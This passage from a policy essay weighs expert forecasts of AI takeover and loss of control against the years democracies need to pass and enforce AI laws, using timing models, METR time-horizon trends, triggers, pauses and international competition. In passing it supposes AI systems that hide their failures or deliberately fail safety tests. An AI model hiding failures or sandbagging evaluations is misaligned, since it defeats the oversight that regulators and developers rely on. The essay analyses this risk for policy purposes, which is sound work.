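| Expert panel | The same | 0.08% | Slow AI progress |
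| Four AI models | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by the end of 2030 | 0.47% | None |

These forecasts differ mainly over how likely a takeover is. They also define the outcome differently, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but that can't explain most of the gap. The AI models' forecast for such a catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01 percent, a thousandth of Christiano's figure for a takeover. Both could be right only if about one takeover in a thousand killed that many people, and Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover.

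A broader definition can also make a forecast sound more alarming. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new precautions. But $100 billion of damage was enough to count as catastrophic, and a society could recover from that.

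The three highest forecasts in the table all assume that nobody slows AI down, so they are suitable for estimating how much time is available if no law intervenes. However, they come from people who were warning the public, and such people are more likely to publish a number than researchers who see little danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The forecasts are personal judgements, and there are no past takeovers to test them against.

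### The case for a later deadline, or none

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly while people stayed in control. After a capability is invented, organisations still have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". That would give people many chances to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient rather than drastically restricting AI.

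Slow adoption would delay dependence on AI and the loss of public leverage, since both require AI to spread through the economy. It offers less protection against a takeover, because AI companies already use their own models every day, and a dangerous system could emerge inside one before other industries adopt it.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which nobody can fully specify. He expects this to slow progress but give people chances to oversee the work. He added that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself without people involved) could break this balance, and he considers it a better target for regulation than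 computing power. Both sides could therefore watch for the same warning sign, a company removing people from the process of building its next model.

Others doubt that this will happen soon. Ramez Naam argues against an imminent intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Patel himself concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness in many jobs. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams notes that each claim about imminent superintelligence covers both the direction of change and its speed and scale. A sceptic can accept the direction, that AI will do more and more AI research, and still expect the change to take 20 years.

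Most steps in AI development have also been reversible so far. A company can withdraw a model or restrict who uses it, and a government can force it to. In June 2026, the American government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The government therefore didn't have to wait for a new statute. The institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it, or take back a training method that a rival has stolen.

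The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review backed by more than 30 governments, found that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause it but were improving in relevant areas. Official definitions also differ on which outcomes count as loss of control and how quickly they might occur.

More discussion may not settle the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about this. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group's estimate moved far towards the other's.

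### Three windows

Each window below runs from December 2026 to a possible point of no return. A law would have to pass early enough to change what companies do before that point.

| Window | Time left | Where the dates come from | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 3 years (late 2027 to late 2029) | Christiano's risk over one and three years, Kokotajlo's "couple of years" | AI soon automates AI research, progress accelerates sharply, nobody slows it and people fail to control the result |
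| Middle | 4 to 14 years (2030 to 2040) | Jurkovic's and Patel's 2030, Erdil's 2040 | AI matches human experts in this period, and loss of control follows soon afterwards |
| Long | More than 20 years (about 2050 or later), or no deadline | The expert panel's median of 2050, Narayanan's "decades" | AI spreads slowly, people keep overseeing its development and voters keep their leverage over government |

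Only Christiano, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic were forecasting loss of control. Patel, Erdil and the expert panel forecast when AI would reach the capability, so using their dates here also assumes that control would fail soon afterward. If people kept control of such systems, the middle window would lengthen and might never close. The gap between 2040 and 2050 depends only on which dates these forecasters happened to give.

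Giving each possible window a probability is more useful than averaging them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. If AI can rapidly improve itself, the deadline may be only a few years away, and if it can't, there may be decades. A compromise date of 2038 might be wrong in either case. Erdil's forecast for capabilities instead gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within three years and an even chance that full automation comes after 2040.

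## Comparing the delay with the time available

A law that slows AI development could arrive in time if the point of no return is at least a few years away and Congress treats the subject as urgent. If that point is only a year away, almost no route through Congress is fast enough. American law as a whole changes much more slowly, and would be only about halfway to its new position after ten years.

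### From a majority to a working law

Suppose that preventing a loss of control requires companies to stop training models above some level of danger. California's SB 53 and the other disclosure laws don't require this, however quickly they followed public opinion. The relevant delay then runs from when a majority forms to when a company first changes its training plans. In the earlier best case for a federal licence law, this delay was 38 months, or 18 if Congress put the main prohibition in the statute and made it effective immediately.

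By August 2023, 40 months before December 2026, a majority of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Those 40 months are two months longer than the best case for the licence law, but elapsed time counts only for the stages that legislators have completed. So far they have only taken up the issue, which takes six months in the best case, so the licence law needs another 32 months and the direct prohibition another 12. If work continued without a break from December 2026, the licence law would change what companies do in August 2029, and the prohibition in December 2027.

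The last date on which Congress could pass either law depends on when the window closes. The licence law needs 26 months after enactment to take effect in practice, and the prohibition needs six.

| Window closes | Last date to pass a licence law | Last date to pass a direct prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | October 2025 (already past) | June 2027 |
| December 2029 | October 2027 | June 2029 |
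| December 2030 | October 2028 | June 2030 |
| December 2040 | October 2038 | June 2040 |

If the window closes in December 2029, voters can't get a licence law in time by electing different politicians. The Congress elected in November 2026 would have to pass it while Trump is president. A direct prohibition could wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029, but it would have to pass within about five months. If Hashim is right that the new Congress will pass a strong law early in 2027, and that law covers training, a licence system could be working by the middle of 2029.

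### Policy in general and a single statute

These dates assume that every stage goes well. Past experience is a better guide to what usually happens, but the answer depends on whether we look at policy in general or at one law.

For policy in general, Caughey and Warshaw's estimate of φ = 0.935 implies that a permanent shift in opinion has had a fraction 1 − φⁿ of its eventual effect after n years. For a single licence law to be in time, Congress must pass it at least 26 months before the window closes. Gilens and Page's figures imply that a proposal with 80 percent support has about a 13 percent chance of passing each year. Nobody has measured the rate for salient laws, so the last column uses the 40 percent a year from the earlier invented example.

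| Window closes in | Policy in general: share of eventual effect | Popular law: chance it works in time | Popular and salient law: chance it works in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18% | 11% | 35% |
| 10 years | 49% | 67% | 98% |
| 20 years | 74% | 92% | Over 99% |

The figures for policy in general show how far a large body of mostly old law has moved, little of it urgent. A single statute either passes or doesn't, so after three years a country whose laws had moved 18 percent of the way might have a strict AI law or none at all. A statute also has a minimum delay, because a law that passes in the 35th month of a 36-month window comes too late to have any effect. That is why an ordinary popular law does worse than policy in general over three years and better over ten.

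When time is short, the design of the law matters as much as its popularity. If Congress wrote the prohibition into the statute, the three-year chances would rise from 11 to 30 percent for a popular law and from 35 to 72 percent for a salient one. A licence law would have an even chance within three years only if its yearly chance of passing were about 56 percent, more than four times the rate for popular proposals in Gilens and Page's data.

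The 40 months since August 2023 also count differently in the two calculations. If policy in general has been responding since then, it should have completed about 20 percent of its response, and would reach 35 percent by December 2029. But if a law has the same chance of passing every year, the years already spent waiting don't make it more likely to pass in the next one. In practice, failed bills such as SB 1047 probably help a little, since later drafters can reuse the text.

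### When both times are uncertain

A simple model treats the lag and the window as random. Suppose that each follows an exponential distribution, which means that the event has the same chance of happening in every year until it happens. Suppose also that the lag and the window are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Then

chance that the law comes first = mean window / (mean window + mean lag)

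If the window lasts 10 years on average and the lag averages 5, the chance that the law starts working before the window closes is 10/15, or two-thirds. This is because, in any short period, the law is twice as likely to start working as the window is to close.

Even when the window averages 10 years, twice the lag, the chance of failure is one in three because many windows are short. In this model, about 26 percent close within three years.

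| Mean window | Mean lag of 2 years | Mean lag of 5 years | Mean lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 29% | 17% |
| 10 years | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 30 years | 94% | 86% | 75% |

The chance depends only on the ratio of the average window to the average lag, so doubling the window raises it as much as halving the lag. But people disagree far more about the window than about the lag. With a lag of 5 years, moving from a 2-year window to a 30-year window raises the chance by 57 percentage points. With a 10-year window, cutting the lag from 10 years to 2 raises it by 33 points. The result therefore depends more on the forecast of the window, although legislators have more control over the lag.

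Forecasts of the window can also change faster than any legislature can act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months before this update, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. In November 2026, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Even in the most aggressive version of their earlier model, that much acceleration by November had a less than 4 percent chance. Such a large revision is a reason to take short windows seriously and to expect the estimate to change again.

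When it's unclear whether the window is short or long, averaging the two lengths before using the formula overstates the chance that the law comes first. With a lag of 5 years and even odds of a mean window of 2 or 30 years, that chance is 57 percent. Using the average window of 16 years would give 76 percent, because going from 2 years to 16 raises the chance more than going from 30 to 16 lowers it.

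The model overestimates the chance that a law will take effect in time when the window is short, because it allows the law to start working in the first week. Suppose that 2 of the 5 years of lag are a fixed minimum for writing and enforcing rules, and the other 3 are random. The chance then falls from 67 to 63 percent if the mean window is 10 years, and from 29 to 15 percent if it is 2 years.

### Warning signs can change both the lag and the window

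The lag and the window are probably not independent, because the same event can affect both. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people reconsidering their forecasts because of the METR report, and says Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If legislators listen, the evidence for a shorter window will also have shortened the lag. A frightening accident could shorten the lag too, and might lengthen the window by leading companies to slow down voluntarily.

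The connection can also work the other way. Fast progress might make AI companies so important to the economy that legislators hesitate to restrict them, or produce systems that hide their failures from the public. Companies that expect a strict law might speed up development to finish before it takes effect.

Suppose the mean window is equally likely to be 2 years or 18, and the mean lag is equally likely to be 2 years or 8. The window still averages 10 years and the lag 5.

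| How the lag relates to the window | Chance if the window is short | Chance if the window is long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law comes faster when the window is short | 50% | 69% | 60% |
| No connection | 35% | 80% | 57% |
| Law comes more slowly when the window is short | 20% | 90% | 55% |

The overall chance that the law comes first is about the same whether danger speeds up legislation or slows it down. But if the window is short, that chance is two and a half times as high when danger speeds up legislation as when it slows it down. So someone who already believes the window is short should care a great deal about whether warning signs will be visible and whether officials will act on them.

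### Growth during the delay

Delay does more harm when the thing to be regulated is growing. If a school budget is $10 million short every year, a one-year delay leaves schools short by $10 million and a two-year delay by $20 million. If an AI capability doubles every six months and a law takes two years, the capability is 16 times as great when the law takes effect. If the law took effect six months earlier, the capability would be only eight times as great.

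For several years, researchers have measured the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the system is expected to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can work by itself.

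METR's original paper in March 2025 found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time at a little over four months for models released since 2023. At those rates, the horizon would grow as follows while a law was on its way:

| Doubling time | In 12 months (direct prohibition) | In 24 months | In 32 months (licence law) |
|---|---|---|---|
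| 7 months | 3 times | 11 times | 24 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 40 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 256 times |

A law drafted for the AI systems of December 2026 would therefore take effect when the systems in use were very different. By then, its definition of a dangerous model might cover almost every new model, or fail to cover the methods companies had started to use.

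The trend looks fairly solid. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which speeds up without limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Even a small error compounds, though. A doubling time of four months means 64-fold growth over two years, but growth would be about 44-fold if the doubling time were 10 percent longer and about 102-fold if it were 10 percent shorter.

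The horizons are less certain, and ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the horizons double every four months, that error moves the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months, which matters for a one-year window but very little for a ten-year one.

A horizon 64 times as long also doesn't make a system 64 times as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how task length relates to difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason not to treat every doubling of the horizon as the same amount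 of progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work grew as fast as on the benchmark, a factor of 33 would put real work about five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months each. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, so the lag could be longer. His figures are a good reason to expect more time than the benchmark alone suggests. But if a law takes years to work, AI systems would still be well beyond those its drafters knew by the time it took effect.

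Even a government that responds every year can fall behind if the strictness needed to keep AI under control keeps rising. Suppose it rises by half a point a year, and legislators close a tenth of the gap each year. The gap widens until it levels off at five points, where the tenth that legislators close equals the half point added each year. The law keeps getting stricter but doesn't catch up. If the strictness needed doubled at regular intervals instead, the gap would never stop growing.

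### When delay makes policy overshoot

A delayed response can also overshoot. If a house takes hours to warm up, someone who keeps turning up the heating because the room still feels cold will end up too hot. In *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, Gros (2017) used a model from physics to ask when something similar would happen to a democracy.

The model has two quantities, D for the state of a country's democracy and V for the values of its voters:

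T_D × (rate of change of D) = V(t − T) − D(t)

T_V × (rate of change of V) = σ(D(t)) − V(t)

In the first equation, institutions move towards the values that voters held T years ago, and T_D is the time institutions take to adjust. In the second, σ(D) falls as D rises, so voters want less of something when they have more of it, as in the thermostatic model. T_V is the time over which basic political values change, and β measures how sharply voters react to a departure from what they consider normal.

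Gros sets T and T_D at 4 years each and T_V at 15. The first two are rough allowances for elections and political decisions, and the third comes from research on how support for democracy differs between generations. Voters' reaction time is then about 30/β years, so opinion moves faster when β is higher.

If voters react slowly enough, the system settles after a shock. Above a critical value of β, it swings back and forth indefinitely. With β at 20 and a fixed four-year delay, each cycle lasts about 24.5 years. Without a delay, the system is stable however quickly voters react.

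The threshold depends on how Gros represents the delay. These reaction times come from applying 30/β to his critical values:

| Delay in the model | Critical β | Unstable if opinion moves faster than |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 years | 11.4 | 32 months |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 8 years | 13.7 | 26 months |
| 4 years on average, with recent opinion counting most | 24.1 | 15 months |
| 1 year on average, with recent opinion counting most | 50.7 | 7 months |

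Gros's main estimate of 7 to 15 months comes from the last two rows, where older political messages count for less, an assumption he considers realistic. The general result that delay and fast reactions produce swings is more reliable than any of these figures. With an exact four-year delay, the system takes around three decades to recover from a shock even when β is about 7.5, well below the critical value.

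There is little evidence that real democracies behave like this. Gros points to Australian polls in which values rose and fell over about 20 years, but says that testing the model would take far more data. American concern about AI doesn't fit the pattern of constant, fast movement either, since it jumped once and then stayed level for three years.

The model could still describe a possible future for AI law. An accident leads voters to demand strict rules, the rules arrive years later when voters care more about growth, and a new government relaxes them just as more capable systems appear. Each lax period would be more dangerous than the one before. But in Gros's model the country always moves around the same balance point, so it can eventually correct its mistakes. He notes that the model doesn't describe a transition out of democracy. It also wouldn't describe a country that had lost control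 of AI and could no longer correct its mistakes.

### An error that removes the means of correction

The main argument against relying on the thermostat is that it corrects errors only after people have felt them. If loss of control over AI becomes irreversible before most people notice it, public demand for a correction will come too late to produce one.

The argument is strong on what happens after the point of no return, but it overstates how much people must suffer before they react. In the thermostatic model, demand depends on how much of a policy people want, which fear can change. Americans wanted more defence spending when they felt threatened by the Soviet Union, and Congress provided it without waiting for an attack. Most Americans already worry that AI could threaten human survival, so the public doesn't need a catastrophe to start asking for limits.

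But voters who express concern about AI put little pressure on legislators if they vote on other issues. Very few Americans named AI as their most important issue in 2026, so legislators could ignore them with little electoral risk. In the Soviet case, Congress also had an existing budget that it could raise within a year. A new kind of restriction on AI takes years of work after the public makes clear what it wants.

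Officials can act before voters press them. The European Commission, for example, proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed. In Gros's model, a government that adapts continuously to what voters want now, without the time lag, is stable at any level of sensitivity. But elections give officials a reason to anticipate only the problems voters might punish them for. A president who fails to prevent a recession may lose the next election, but after an AI takeover there may be no election in which voters could respond, and if the takeover comes ten years after the president's failure, someone else will be in office. Officials who prevent a loss of control must therefore do so partly out of their own fear or sense of duty.

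One law might also be enough, so slow change in policy as a whole doesn't prove that voters are powerless. This is the best reply to the argument, based on the 45-year figure for state law, that democracy can't regulate AI. The reply holds only if the law restricts the dangerous activity, stays in force and still fits the technology years later. A weak but well-publicized law could make things worse by satisfying voters' demand for regulation without reducing the danger.

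Delay also has benefits. It gives legislators time to learn whether a danger is real, so that not every scare becomes law. A rash law could keep useful medicines or scientific tools from people, protect large companies from smaller competitors, or drive research to places with fewer safeguards. It might also be hard to remove, because the slowness that delays new laws also delays their repeal.

Suppose, for example, that a restriction costs society one unit for each year it is in force, and that waiting a year would show whether it is necessary. There is an 80 percent chance that it is unnecessary, and a 2 percent chance that waiting would make it too late to prevent an irreversible loss. If legislators can remove an unnecessary law after one year, acting now costs one extra unit, which is worthwhile if the loss would be worse than 50 years of the law's costs (1 ÷ 0.02). If an unnecessary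 law would instead stay in force for ten years, the expected extra cost is 8.2 units, and the loss would have to exceed 410 years of costs.

A recoverable harm is unlikely to cause a loss that large, so waiting is usually sensible. Preventing the permanent loss of human control might be worth even 410 years of costs, as long as the 2 percent is realistic. Someone who thought the true figure was 0.01 percent would need a loss 200 times as large to reach the same conclusion. The case for acting before the evidence is clear therefore depends heavily on the forecasts, and is much easier to make for a law that is easy to undo.

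### Triggers set in advance

Legislators can shorten the lag by now passing a law that restricts AI development only if a specified event occurs. For example, a statute might require companies to stop training larger models once an official test shows that AI can do AI research without people. Congress would have debated and drafted the law before the danger appeared, so only enforcement would remain, which would take six months in the best case.

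The trigger has to come well before the danger. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8 times during six months of enforcement, so the trigger would have to be at about a third of the dangerous level. If the measurement could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3, the trigger would have to fall to about 15 percent. With that safety margin, the law would begin to restrict companies about 11 months before the dangerous level, when most systems would probably still be safe. This calculation assumes that someone knows where the dangerous level is.

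In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had already said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A company told to stop because its model had passed a 20-hour threshold could reasonably have disputed the result.

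METR's published measurements also cover public models, while a dangerous system might first appear inside a company. A trigger would need inspectors with access to unreleased models, and tests that a capable system couldn't deliberately fail. Legislators could instead choose an event easier to observe, such as a company removing people from building its next model, although companies might dispute what counts as removing them.

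### Standing powers and temporary limits

A standing power lets an agency stop a model or a training run without a new statute. It works better than a trigger when the danger is unexpected, because officials don't have to predict its exact form. The American government's use of export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how quickly an existing power can work.

The agency might misuse such a power to favour one company or punish a critic of the president. It might also never use it, as OSHA hardly used its emergency powers for decades. How much evidence the law requires therefore matters a great deal. An agency that must prove a catastrophe is likely may fail to do so until one is under way, but if it needs only a suspicion, companies can't plan and courts may object. A compromise would let the agency order a short halt on limited evidence and require more evidence to extend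 it.

Temporary limits give legislators more time to pass a permanent law. Suppose the mean window is 2 years and the mean lag is 5, and companies stop all dangerous work for one year while legislators continue theirs. The chance that the law passes before the window closes rises from 29 to 42 percent. With a mean window of 10 years, it rises only from 67 to 73 percent. A pause is therefore worth more to people who think the window is short, although companies give up the same year of work in either case.

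A pause has less effect if companies keep collecting chips and ideas during it, because they could catch up quickly when it ends. An expiry date makes an unnecessary limit easier to remove, but it also changes who benefits from gridlock. Opponents of regulation already win before a pause if Congress does nothing. With an expiry date, they also win if Congress does nothing as the pause runs out, because supporters need a new law to extend it. Legislators could avoid this by letting an agency renew the limit if developers failed a safety test, though this would give the agency more power.

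### Developers in other countries

A national law can prevent a loss of control only if nobody else builds the same system. If American companies are six months ahead of their foreign rivals when the law stops them, it may delay the system by only six months. The delay could be longer if the rivals had been copying American methods, since they would have nothing new to copy. Lifland and colleagues warn that if companies soon build AI able to replace their researchers, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. They favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

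If two countries each have a mean lag of 5 years and act independently, the mean time until both have acted is 7.5 years. With a mean window of 10 years, the chance that both act in time is 53 percent, compared with 67 percent for one country alone. With a mean window of 2 years, the chance is 13 percent for both and 29 percent for one.

If the second government is China's, the evidence about how quickly democracies follow opinion doesn't apply, because its leaders face no competitive national elections. But they have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and an agreement could bring both governments to act at the same time. Each would also accept limits at home more easily if it could check that the other was keeping to them.
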